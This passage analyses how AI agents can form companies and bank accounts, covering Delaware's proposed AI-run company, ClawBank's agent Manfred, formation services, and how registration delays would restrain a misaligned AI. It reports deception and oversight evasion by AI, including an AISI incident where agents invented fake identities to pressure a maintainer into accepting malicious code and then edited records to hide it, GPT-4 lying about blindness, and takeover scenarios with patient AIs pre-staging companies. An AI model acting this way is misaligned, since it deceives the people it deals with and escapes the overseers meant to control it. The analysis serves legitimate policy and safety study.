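Driftwood would have trouble at the bank whatever a judge decided, because it has no human in control for the bank to identify. If Milo had opened the account before he resigned, the bank could restrict the account after learning that he had left.

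### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, agreed with Bayern about the law and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that programs could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that they would do best in crime and terrorism. Prison doesn't deter a program, so its biggest advantage over humans would be in work they avoid for fear of being caught. Controlling a company would also let a program trade without revealing that no human was in charge.

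LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent companies from operating with no human in control. If the rules change in one place, a company can quickly move its registration to another. Governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones lack a human in control. Places that compete for registration fees also have little reason to turn companies away.

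His point about ignorance is weaker in Britain than it was in 2018, since a new company's director now has to prove their identity. It still holds for registries in Delaware and Wyoming. His argument about crime also needs qualifying. Human criminals can already hide behind nominees, so an AI-run company adds little secrecy. The main difference is that the police can eventually arrest a human but not an AI.

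### State bans

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features such as rivers. An AI agent therefore couldn't claim to be a person in order to become a member of an LLC in those states. The laws don't clearly apply to Driftwood, where the company is the legal person and the program only makes the company's decisions.

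Ohio legislators proposed a broader ban in 2025. House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and from owning property. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026), a personal blog post, describes the bill as pending.

Even if the bill passed, a human manager could follow a program's advice in every decision. A ban in one state might also have little effect on companies formed elsewhere, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about who may manage it. A Delaware LLC might therefore be able to keep its management arrangements while doing business in Ohio.

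### Manfred's company

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a start-up that provides companies, bank accounts and crypto wallets for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company. ClawBank said the agent had also obtained an EIN, a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet, and claimed that no AI agent had done this before (Griffin 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*).

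Nearly all the evidence comes from ClawBank. Its founder, Justice Conder, emailed a statement to CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, according to Claw Times (2026). In July, Unchained, another crypto outlet, summarized CoinDesk's report and attributed the claim of a first to ClawBank. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by the blockchain services firm BlockEden.xyz, raises useful legal questions but gives no independent evidence that the filing took place as described.

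The accounts also disagree about basic facts. Griffin's headline calls the company a corporation, which in Delaware would need human directors, while BlockEden.xyz, Claw Times and Rentier Digital call it an LLC. BlockEden.xyz says no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times says a human has to co-sign the first filing, and Rentier Digital says Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor, but neither gives a source.

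| ClawBank's claim | Evidence for it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Manfred formed a company | ClawBank's statement | The registered name, the state and the company number, which BlockEden.xyz, Rentier Digital and Claw Times don't give |
| It got an EIN within seconds | ClawBank's statement; the speed is normal for an online application | The name of the responsible party on the form |
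| It opened an insured bank account | ClawBank's statement | The name of the bank and of the human it identified |
| It did all this autonomously | Conder's statement | A record of Conder's instructions and of any step he took himself |

The speed of the EIN suggests that the application named a human. The IRS issues an EIN within seconds only through its online service, which requires a responsible party with a Social Security number or an ITIN. Manfred could have neither, so the application either named a human, most likely Conder, or contained false information. BlockEden.xyz describes the same two possibilities.

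The bank account raises a similar problem because the bank also had to identify a human. BlockEden.xyz concludes that the bank either accepted a human's documents or made an exception that nobody has explained. The first is much more likely.

If Manfred's company is in Ohio, where Conder has a software firm, state rules would also have required some human involvement. The Ohio Revised Code's *Articles of organization* (2021) requires one or more "persons" to sign the articles, so an AI agent can fill in the form but would need somebody the law recognizes to sign it. The company's local agent must also accept the appointment in writing.

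Most plausibly, Conder or another human was the owner on paper and had passed the necessary checks, while the software filled in and submitted the forms. Completing several steps that a founder normally does by hand would still be an achievement for the agent, but it wouldn't show that an AI can get a company without a human.

In July, ClawBank and a firm called Shodai announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a Ricardian contract, which ties a legal document to computer code that carries out its terms. The agents agreed to trade a logo, with one milestone. Conder told Unchained that he had given them a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The deal was small and the companies involved have an interest in the result, but it fits the same pattern, in which a human chose the goal and set up the conditions and the agents handled the details.

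### Services that file for a human

On 28 May 2026, Meow, the financial technology firm that accepts account applications before an EIN arrives, began letting AI agents form companies for its customers. Arvanaghi (2026) explains in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that a customer can ask an AI model such as Anthropic's Claude to form a company in any US state, open a bank account, issue a card and send an invoice, all in one conversation.

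In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, Crawford (2026) describes using Claude to form a Delaware LLC. Claude asked him what type of company he wanted, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner would be. He then verified his identity on his phone through Plaid, a financial technology company, using his Social Security number, driving licence and a selfie. Claude received only a token confirming that he had passed. It filed the certificate, applied for the EIN and prepared the bank application. Once the EIN arrived, the application went to Meow's partner bank for review. The first invoice went to a friend who had agreed in advance to receive it.

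Meow claims in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* that the company, account, card and invoice are all ready about fifteen minutes after the identity check. This seems unlikely for Delaware, whose fastest service aims for half an hour and doesn't guarantee it. Crawford acknowledges that the time to get an EIN can vary and that the bank may look more closely at unusual owners, but he doesn't say how long his own company took. Filing in Wyoming would remove the registry's delay, but not delays from the EIN or the bank.

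By default, agents can't move money on their own, and the human customer decides whether to allow wire transfers and how much the agent may spend. The Miami Herald cites a forecast by the analytics firm SAS that banks will face many more disputes over purchases by AI agents. A spending limit reduces the cost of a mistake, but the customer and the bank can still disagree about who authorized a purchase within the limit.

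Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* lists the bank's requirements, which include photo identification for everyone authorized to sign for the account. An AI agent can't supply a passport, though it can control the company's email address. Meow also suggests that a customer's holding company wholly own each agent's LLC, much as Fennimore Holdings owns Ruth's shares in Saltmarsh Kayaks.

Labasky's Clawprint is a similar service that forms Wyoming LLCs for agents. Each LLC is legally owned by a human sponsor, who must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number, and an operating agreement gives the agent authority to run the business. Labasky estimates one to five business days for the EIN, two to five for the bank account, and three to ten days in total. The site that hosts the tool has flagged it as suspicious, which is a reason for founders to be cautious about giving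 it their details.

These services make it easier for one human to have many companies. Arvanaghi suggests that every new product or agent could have its own LLC and bank account. A verified customer might start several in a week with little effort, but the IRS issues only one EIN a day to each responsible party, which would delay anyone who wanted dozens at once.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

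Delaware is considering a new kind of company for businesses that AI agents run. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, announced the plan in July in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Norm Ai builds laws and regulations into AI systems. In 2023, Nay argued in *Science* that the law in several states didn't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

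An Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would have an AI agent as its manager and a single member, either a human or another organization. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The member would have to provide enough capital, but otherwise wouldn't owe the company's debts unless it used the company for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The agent would have to keep a log of its activities. The company could do any lawful business except banking.

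An AIC would operate inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which selected businesses can try something new under supervision. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state Supreme Court, the chair of the state's AI Commission, and outside lawyers and technologists. The company would have to tell the people it dealt with that it was a test entity without the state's endorsement, when the test would end, and how to complain. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it.

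*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes further limits in the draft bill. Before an AIC starts work, its owner would have to build rules into the AI about what it may do, and the AI would check each planned action against them. The sandbox would last 30 months, and individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. If Delaware enacted the bill in June 2027, a company would have to start by June 2028 to complete a 24-month test before the law expired.

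#### The case for it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law provides for them. A recognized company would give a customer someone to sue and capital to collect from. If the United States did not recognize such companies, they argue, the activity would move offshore or to anonymous systems that no court can reach. They compare the AIC with earlier kinds of company that were controversial at first and later became common.

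Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject when so many businesses register there (*‘Not putting brakes on’*). Governor Matt Meyer said the state should regulate AI within a confined space, and called the regulation "loose" because nobody is sure where AI is going.

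Delaware also has a financial reason to act. Its more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Fasken, and Texas and Nevada are competing for them. Patibanda-Sanchez has indicated that income from AICs is part of the reason for the plan. This is the kind of competition for fees that LoPucki warned about, though that doesn't make the plan a bad one.

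Businesses don't have to choose between an AIC and an anonymous offshore system, which weakens the argument about activity moving elsewhere. An AI agent can already run an ordinary LLC that a human owns, as Meow's customers show. Anyone in a hurry would also prefer the LLC because it doesn't need a committee's approval.

#### The case against it

WHYY reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about companies outsourcing liability. Suppose Ruth puts $50,000 into an AIC that rents out kayaks, and its agent rents a customer one with a cracked hull. The customer is injured, and a court awards her $400,000. If the company has only its original $50,000, she can't collect the other $350,000 unless she can hold Ruth responsible for providing too little capital.

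An ordinary LLC with $50,000 might leave the customer just as badly off, since Delaware sets no minimum capital for one. Ruth would have a clearer duty to fund the AIC than an LLC. But if Milo had knowingly sent out the cracked kayak himself, the customer might also have been able to sue him. An AIC has no human manager to sue, so its capital matters more. Fasken asks whether riskier businesses should have to hold more capital, buy insurance or provide a parent-company guarantee.

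Fasken also points out that much of the law on corporate wrongdoing depends on what a company's people knew or intended, and an AIC might have no people making decisions. The draft uses presumptions about what the AI knew and intended, but it is unclear how a court would apply them. Conscience and the risk of prison or of damage to their reputations and careers also deter many human managers before any lawsuit starts. An AIC would lack these deterrents.

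Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the state had said too little about who could enter the sandbox. Patibanda-Sanchez has denied that the aim is to shield anyone from liability, saying the state wants to define where liability falls. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

Recent incidents have made the question of control harder to dismiss. In July, AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's subcommittee on the sandbox, pointed out that those agents had escaped a technical sandbox, a sealed computing environment, whereas the state is proposing a legal one. He compared the difference to that between "a firewall and a fire code". He is right that the two differ, but a fire inspector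 can examine a building directly, while the Delaware scheme relies partly on a log that the agent keeps. Fasken notes reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs. The log would be stronger evidence if it came from a system that the agent couldn't alter.

#### Congress and the timetable

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer's administration about the plan in October 2026. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, Comer feared that it could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also feared that hidden interests could use the rules to shut out competitors. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the bill. The firm said its lawyers had helped write the state's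 company laws for generations.

The committee asked for documents by 9 November, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", going back to 1 January 2025. A letter like this can't stop a state from passing a company law, though WHYY suggests Congress may be exploring limits on what states can do about AI. Delaware's legislature is due to return in January 2027 and could consider the bill then.

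### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a different kind of AI-run company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp. They start from the problem that AI agents are hard to tell apart. A single request may involve dozens of copies of one model working with programs from other companies, and some of them may exist for only minutes. If one causes harm, an investigator has to find out which human was responsible and which AI to restrain.

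An A-corp would belong to identifiable humans, but AIs would run it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass narrower permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment would count as the company's act only if it carried the certificate. If an agent made a fraudulent purchase in the company's name, an investigator could use the certificate to identify the company and the ownership record to identify the human owner.

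Arbel and colleagues also want the company to influence the AIs. They argue that an AI needs resources to achieve its goals, which an A-corp would hold. The AIs in control would have a reason to share the certificate only with others that had the same goals, since anyone else might waste the money. Over time, each A-corp would behave like a single agent that a court could deter with a fine.

This argument depends on the company's property mattering to the AI. A fine of $10,000 might deter an agent that needed the money to buy computing time, but it would have less effect on one that had another source of funds or had nearly finished its task. The tracing part depends on an accurate ownership record, and a nominee could hold the shares in an A-corp as easily as in any other company. Arbel and colleagues accept that too few companies would adopt the scheme by choice, so they discuss making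 it compulsory.

### A human at formation and at every sale

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network doubts that penalties can deter an AI. Writing in ACAMS Today, he imagines a user who asks an AI agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test its design by selling shoes, and impersonates a human to form a company or buy a shelf company. The user never asked for a business, and the agent can't go to prison. It might also form hundreds of companies, each with limited liability.

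Knobel would require at least one human to take part in forming any company and to accept responsibility for it. Until officials can reliably detect fake video, he would suspend remote formation and make that human appear in person, perhaps at a police station or a bank. Countries could also require a local resident, or have a licensed professional confirm that the human was there. The same check would apply whenever a company changed owners, so an AI couldn't avoid it by buying a shelf company.

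| Proposal | Owner | Who runs the company | Check on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | One human or organization | An AI agent | A committee decides whether to admit the company |
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | AIs that hold a digital certificate | A record links the company to its owners |
| Knobel's minimum human | Any owner, with at least one human responsible | Unspecified, provided a human stays involved and liable | In person, at formation and at each change of owner |

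A visit in person would probably stop an agent that had only a forged passport image and a fabricated video, but not one that hired somebody to attend. Knobel proposes making that person liable, and New Zealand's experience with nominee directors gives this some support.

The burden would fall mainly on honest founders abroad. Inés, who can now register a Wyoming LLC from her home in Uruguay, would have to fly in or find a local resident to take responsibility for it. EU countries would have to change a directive that requires them to offer online formation for at least some private companies. Estonia would have to give up much of what makes e-Residency attractive, although its e-residents already appear in person once to collect their cards.

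American states would face a more basic obstacle to the check on new owners, because the registries in Delaware and Wyoming aren't notified when an LLC is sold.

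## How much company formation would slow an AI

Knobel's shoe-selling agent forms a company because it takes a vague request too far. Other writers worry about AI that has larger aims and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend. In a scenario from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires freelancers online, who set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings.

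In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a huge number of AIs, each about as capable as a human, working together against humanity. They would need servers that nobody could switch off, and he suggests that human allies could rent servers and property for them. On paper it would all belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice the danger. Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative, and he doesn't discuss company registries. But people who rent servers on a large scale, hire staff or hold a lot of money usually do it through a company.

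### The claim that waiting would hold it back

An AI can fill in a form in seconds, but it can't make a registry clerk or a bank's reviewer work faster. Somebody might therefore argue that the time it takes to form a company would restrain a misaligned AI. That argument needs four premises:

1. The AI needs a company of its own.
2. Each company takes a fixed time to form.
3. The waits can't overlap.
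4. Nobody can get the waiting done in advance.

If all four are true, the total time is the AI's own work divided by its speed, plus the waiting:

T = W / s + D

W is the work in hours at human speed, s is how many times faster than a human the AI works, and D is the time spent waiting for other people. Suppose Milo needs 8 hours to choose a name, write an operating agreement and fill in the forms, and the registry takes 24 hours. He has his company after 32 hours. An AI that works 50 times as fast does the same work in about ten minutes and has the company after 24.2 hours. The second column adds a week for the bank's review. An online EIN takes minutes, so the totals don't include it.

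| Speed | Registry only | Registry, then a week at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 32 hours | 200 hours |
| 50 times human | 24.2 hours | 192.2 hours |
| Unlimited | 24 hours | 192 hours |

The 50-fold speed-up saves about a quarter of the time in the first case and 4 percent in the second. Making the AI another ten times faster would save about nine more minutes. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the part of a job that has to run in sequence.

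The arithmetic is sound, but it only matters if the premises are true.

### It may not need its own company

Milo's agent already runs Saltmarsh Kayaks, which has a bank account, a lease and customers. If the agent's goals differed from his, it could misuse that company without forming another. Karnofsky describes a larger version, in which AIs running on a business's own servers appear to work for it while using the machines for their own ends. He also thinks AIs could make some deals themselves, by signing digitally and paying by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

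A company would still be useful to an AI that had lost access to its operator's accounts. Landlords and employees are used to dealing with companies, and a lease in a company's name stays in force after the person who helped arrange it leaves. The premise that an AI would want a company is therefore most plausible for an AI working outside any business and least plausible for one that a business already trusts.

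Making companies harder to get could also have a drawback. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their AI-run corporation would give resources to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They answer that without a company, such an AI would gather resources in less visible ways, whereas a court can confiscate a company's assets and dissolve it. This is reasonable if the money is still there when the court acts. In the North Korean case, nearly all of it had probably gone by the time the government seized the accounts.

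### The waits vary, and some are for sale

In the example, Milo paid $50 for 24-hour registry service. He could instead pay $1,000 for one-hour service, or file in Wyoming and have no registry wait. Filing in Wyoming would cut the AI's total from 192.2 hours to 168.2, and all but ten minutes of that would be spent waiting for the bank.

The week allowed for opening a bank account is an assumption. In the timetable for Milo, Inés, Hannah and Tomas, opening the account took between a day and four weeks, and the whole process took between 2 and 148 days.

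Paying extra shortens the wait at a registry because the registry does the same work for every applicant and can handle the paying ones first. It helps much less at a bank or the Estonian police, where someone has to decide whether to accept the applicant. Those waits also get longer when the applicant looks unusual. An AI with no address, work history or tax record would either look unusual or have to lie, so it could expect a longer review than Milo.

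Both kinds of wait could get shorter as offices automate. Singapore's registry already approves most companies within minutes, and Estonia plans to replace the trip to collect a card with a phone app. A safeguard that depends on slow offices would therefore weaken as those offices improved their service to honest founders.

### Filing many applications at once

An AI that wanted ten companies wouldn't have to finish one before starting the next. One at a time, ten companies would take about 1,922 hours, or 80 days. If the AI prepared all ten and filed them together, they would take 193.6 hours, because the ten waits would run side by side. For n companies, the formula becomes:

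T = nW / s + D

The AI's speed starts to matter when it files in bulk, because more companies can arrive at the same time as the first, though the first arrives no sooner. The table uses the same 8 hours of work and 192 hours of waiting, and assumes the offices accept every application at once.

| Companies | Human speed | 50 times human speed | How many times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 hours | 192.2 hours | 1.04 |
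| 10 | 272 hours | 193.6 hours | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 8,192 hours | 352 hours | 23 |

Preparing 1,000 applications would take a human about four years of full-time work, so paperwork is what limits a human. An AI would be limited instead by whatever the offices require for each application.

The IRS requires each company to name a human as its responsible party, and it issues each responsible party at most one EIN a day. If Ruth were the responsible party for ten American companies, the tenth would get its EIN 13 days after the first, and forming all ten would take three weeks instead of eight days. With Ruth alone, a thousand companies would take about four years, whether an AI or a human did the paperwork. Under the current limit, an AI could go faster only by naming more people. If the IRS raised the limit to ten a day, as it once told auditors it would, the thousand companies would take about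 five months.

Using a published estimate of computing costs, Karnofsky calculates that a developer could run several hundred million copies of a human-level AI for a year with the computing power it had used to train the first. The copies could fill in any number of forms, but they would have no passports or Social Security numbers of their own.

Only the tasks that need a company have to wait for one, so an AI could also spend the delay finding customers, writing software or looking for a warehouse. If it had nothing else to do, it would lose 9,600 hours of work at human speed during a 192-hour delay, which is more than four years of a full-time job.

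### Waiting in advance

Most of the waiting can happen long before anyone needs the company. An Estonian card lasts five years, and Hannah can reuse her British identity code for her next company. Milo could form a Wyoming LLC in March, open its account in April and leave the company idle until he needs it in October.

If somebody starts L hours before they need the company, they are delayed by D − L hours, or not at all if L is longer than D. An AI that expected to need a company in a month could start today, and a 192-hour wait would not delay it. Karnofsky describes AIs that would be patient in this way, comparing them to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated attacks until they see a real chance of winning.

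The eight-day wait matters most to an AI that needs a company suddenly, for example because its operator has noticed something wrong and is about to shut it down.

#### Buying a company instead

The AI could also skip the registration wait by buying a shelf company, which somebody else has already registered. In the example, this would save the registry's 24 hours but not the bank's week, so the AI would have a usable company after about 168 hours. Filing online in Wyoming saves just as much time, so buying would help only where registration is slow, as in Germany.

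The purchase would add little else, because an old registration date rarely satisfies a lender or a bank. The AI would also need a seller willing to deal with it, and British sellers now have to check their buyers.

### When registration is cheap and fast

The opposite claim is that cheap, fast registration has already removed the obstacle. A Wyoming LLC costs $102 and exists as soon as the founder finishes the online filing. In April 2026, doola (2026), a company that forms businesses for founders abroad, announced that customers could form a Wyoming LLC through a conversation with Claude or the coding service Replit. The AI asks the questions and passes the answers to doola. The company says the process takes minutes and founders don't need a Social Security number.

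The founder still has to follow a link to doola's site and pay. The minutes also don't include the wait for an EIN, which may take weeks for a founder like Inés. doola has shortened the paperwork (W in the formula), which was already the small part of the total for a single company.

Registration is a weak obstacle, since neither Wyoming nor Delaware would ask who owned an AI's company. Knobel suggests in ACAMS Today that companies with no human behind them may already exist without anyone having checked. Such a company could hold cryptocurrency, but it would have more trouble renting an office or paying staff, because a bank has to identify a human who controls a company before opening its account. ClawBank's agent Manfred probably got its account because there was a human for the bank to identify.

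Fast registration therefore moves the obstacle from the registry to the bank. Whether banks remain an obstacle depends on how well they can tell a real applicant from an invented one without meeting them in person. Knobel does not address that question in his article, except to note that customer due diligence needs to be "AI-proof". The EU has committed to publishing guidelines on remote checks by 2027.

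### AI agents and false identities

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, covers models released up to October 2025. It includes tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing simplified versions of the identity checks that guard financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On a set of 11 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

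The 60 percent is an average over all 11 tasks, so it isn't a pass rate for identity checks. AISI also judged that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

The details are less reassuring for banks, because the models did best at getting money and computing power, and getting money is the part a company helps with. They did worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Models have also improved a great deal since summer 2025, so the current figure is probably higher.

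#### The July 2026 incident

A year later AISI saw agents invent people without being asked to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

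In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It researched the people who ran the project, then created several fake identities and used them to press one of those people to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The person it had pressed refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

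This is weak evidence about banks, because opening a GitHub account doesn't require a passport. The sample is small, and AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to think the challenge had no solution within the rules, but some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. The agent was trying to get a human's approval, which an applicant also needs from a bank's reviewer.

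One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused. Later agents could also reuse a company or a bank account, so the agent that waited to get one might not be the one that benefited.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and isolated the machines within an hour. If the agent had applied for a company on the 25th and faced the 192-hour wait in the example, it would still have been waiting for the bank when AISI stopped it, but the delay would have helped only because the security team was watching the network.

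### Helpers and records

Every human an AI depends on can refuse to help, and some will report it. Suppose each helper has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of reporting the scheme, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 41 percent with five helpers and 88 percent with 20, so a larger operation would be much harder to hide.

The real chance could be far lower, because helpers often don't know whom they are helping. Knobel recalls that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, and claimed to be blind. The freelancers in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* might see nothing odd in a client who wants a company. Helpers who do know may be content with the money. The North Korean scheme depended on several well-paid American helpers and still ran for about three years.

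Many providers in the email experiments refused the business, but a customer who is turned down can try another firm. Refusals would slow an AI more if providers had to report suspicious requests to the authorities and somebody compared the reports.

Records have the same weakness, because they help only if someone checks them in time. A batch of companies often shares a signatory, address, filing date or payment method, and these patterns stay on file. An audit found that applicants had used a handful of Social Security numbers to get thousands of EINs, which the IRS's records already showed. Companies House screens applications before it registers a company. A registry that checks afterwards can help the police trace a company, but the company may have spent its money by then.

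### Delay, or an accountable human

Some of these safeguards only make an applicant wait. Others also require a human who can be held responsible.

| Safeguard | Wait it adds | Human it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's ordinary queue | Two to five weeks, or about a day for $50 | None beyond a signatory and a contact |
| UK identity check | Usually minutes | A director with a verified identity |
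| IRS limit on EINs | None for one company, about four years for 1,000 | A named responsible party |
| Estonian e-Residency | Two to four months for most people | A cardholder whom the police have reviewed |
| Bank review | A day to four weeks, by assumption | An identified owner or controller |
| Knobel's proposal | A visit to an office | Someone who appears in person and accepts liability |

Delaware's long queue would do almost nothing to stop an AI, because anybody can pay to skip it and the clerk doesn't ask who is applying. Hannah passes Britain's identity check in minutes, but an AI can't pass it honestly without a verified human. A registry that approves companies in ten minutes could therefore be harder for an AI to use than one that takes five weeks.

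Requiring a company to involve a human works only if that person is real, can be traced and has something to lose. Nominees in New Zealand became scarce once they risked prosecution, but the first British directors convicted of identity offences received only small fines. Delaware's proposed AI company would answer to a member that could itself be a company, so an investigator might have to work through several owners to reach a person.

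Banks are also starting to consider how to check the agents themselves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes "know-your-agent" checks, which establish which agent is acting, for whom, and what that person has authorised it to do. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, but companies that sell agents increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in its own format. A know-your-agent check would let a bank confirm that Milo's agent was acting for Saltmarsh Kayaks before the agent made a payment. It wouldn't establish that the agent was reliable, which the paper treats as a separate question. An agent pretending to be Milo wouldn't show the bank an agent's credential, so the bank would still need to check whether it was dealing with a human.
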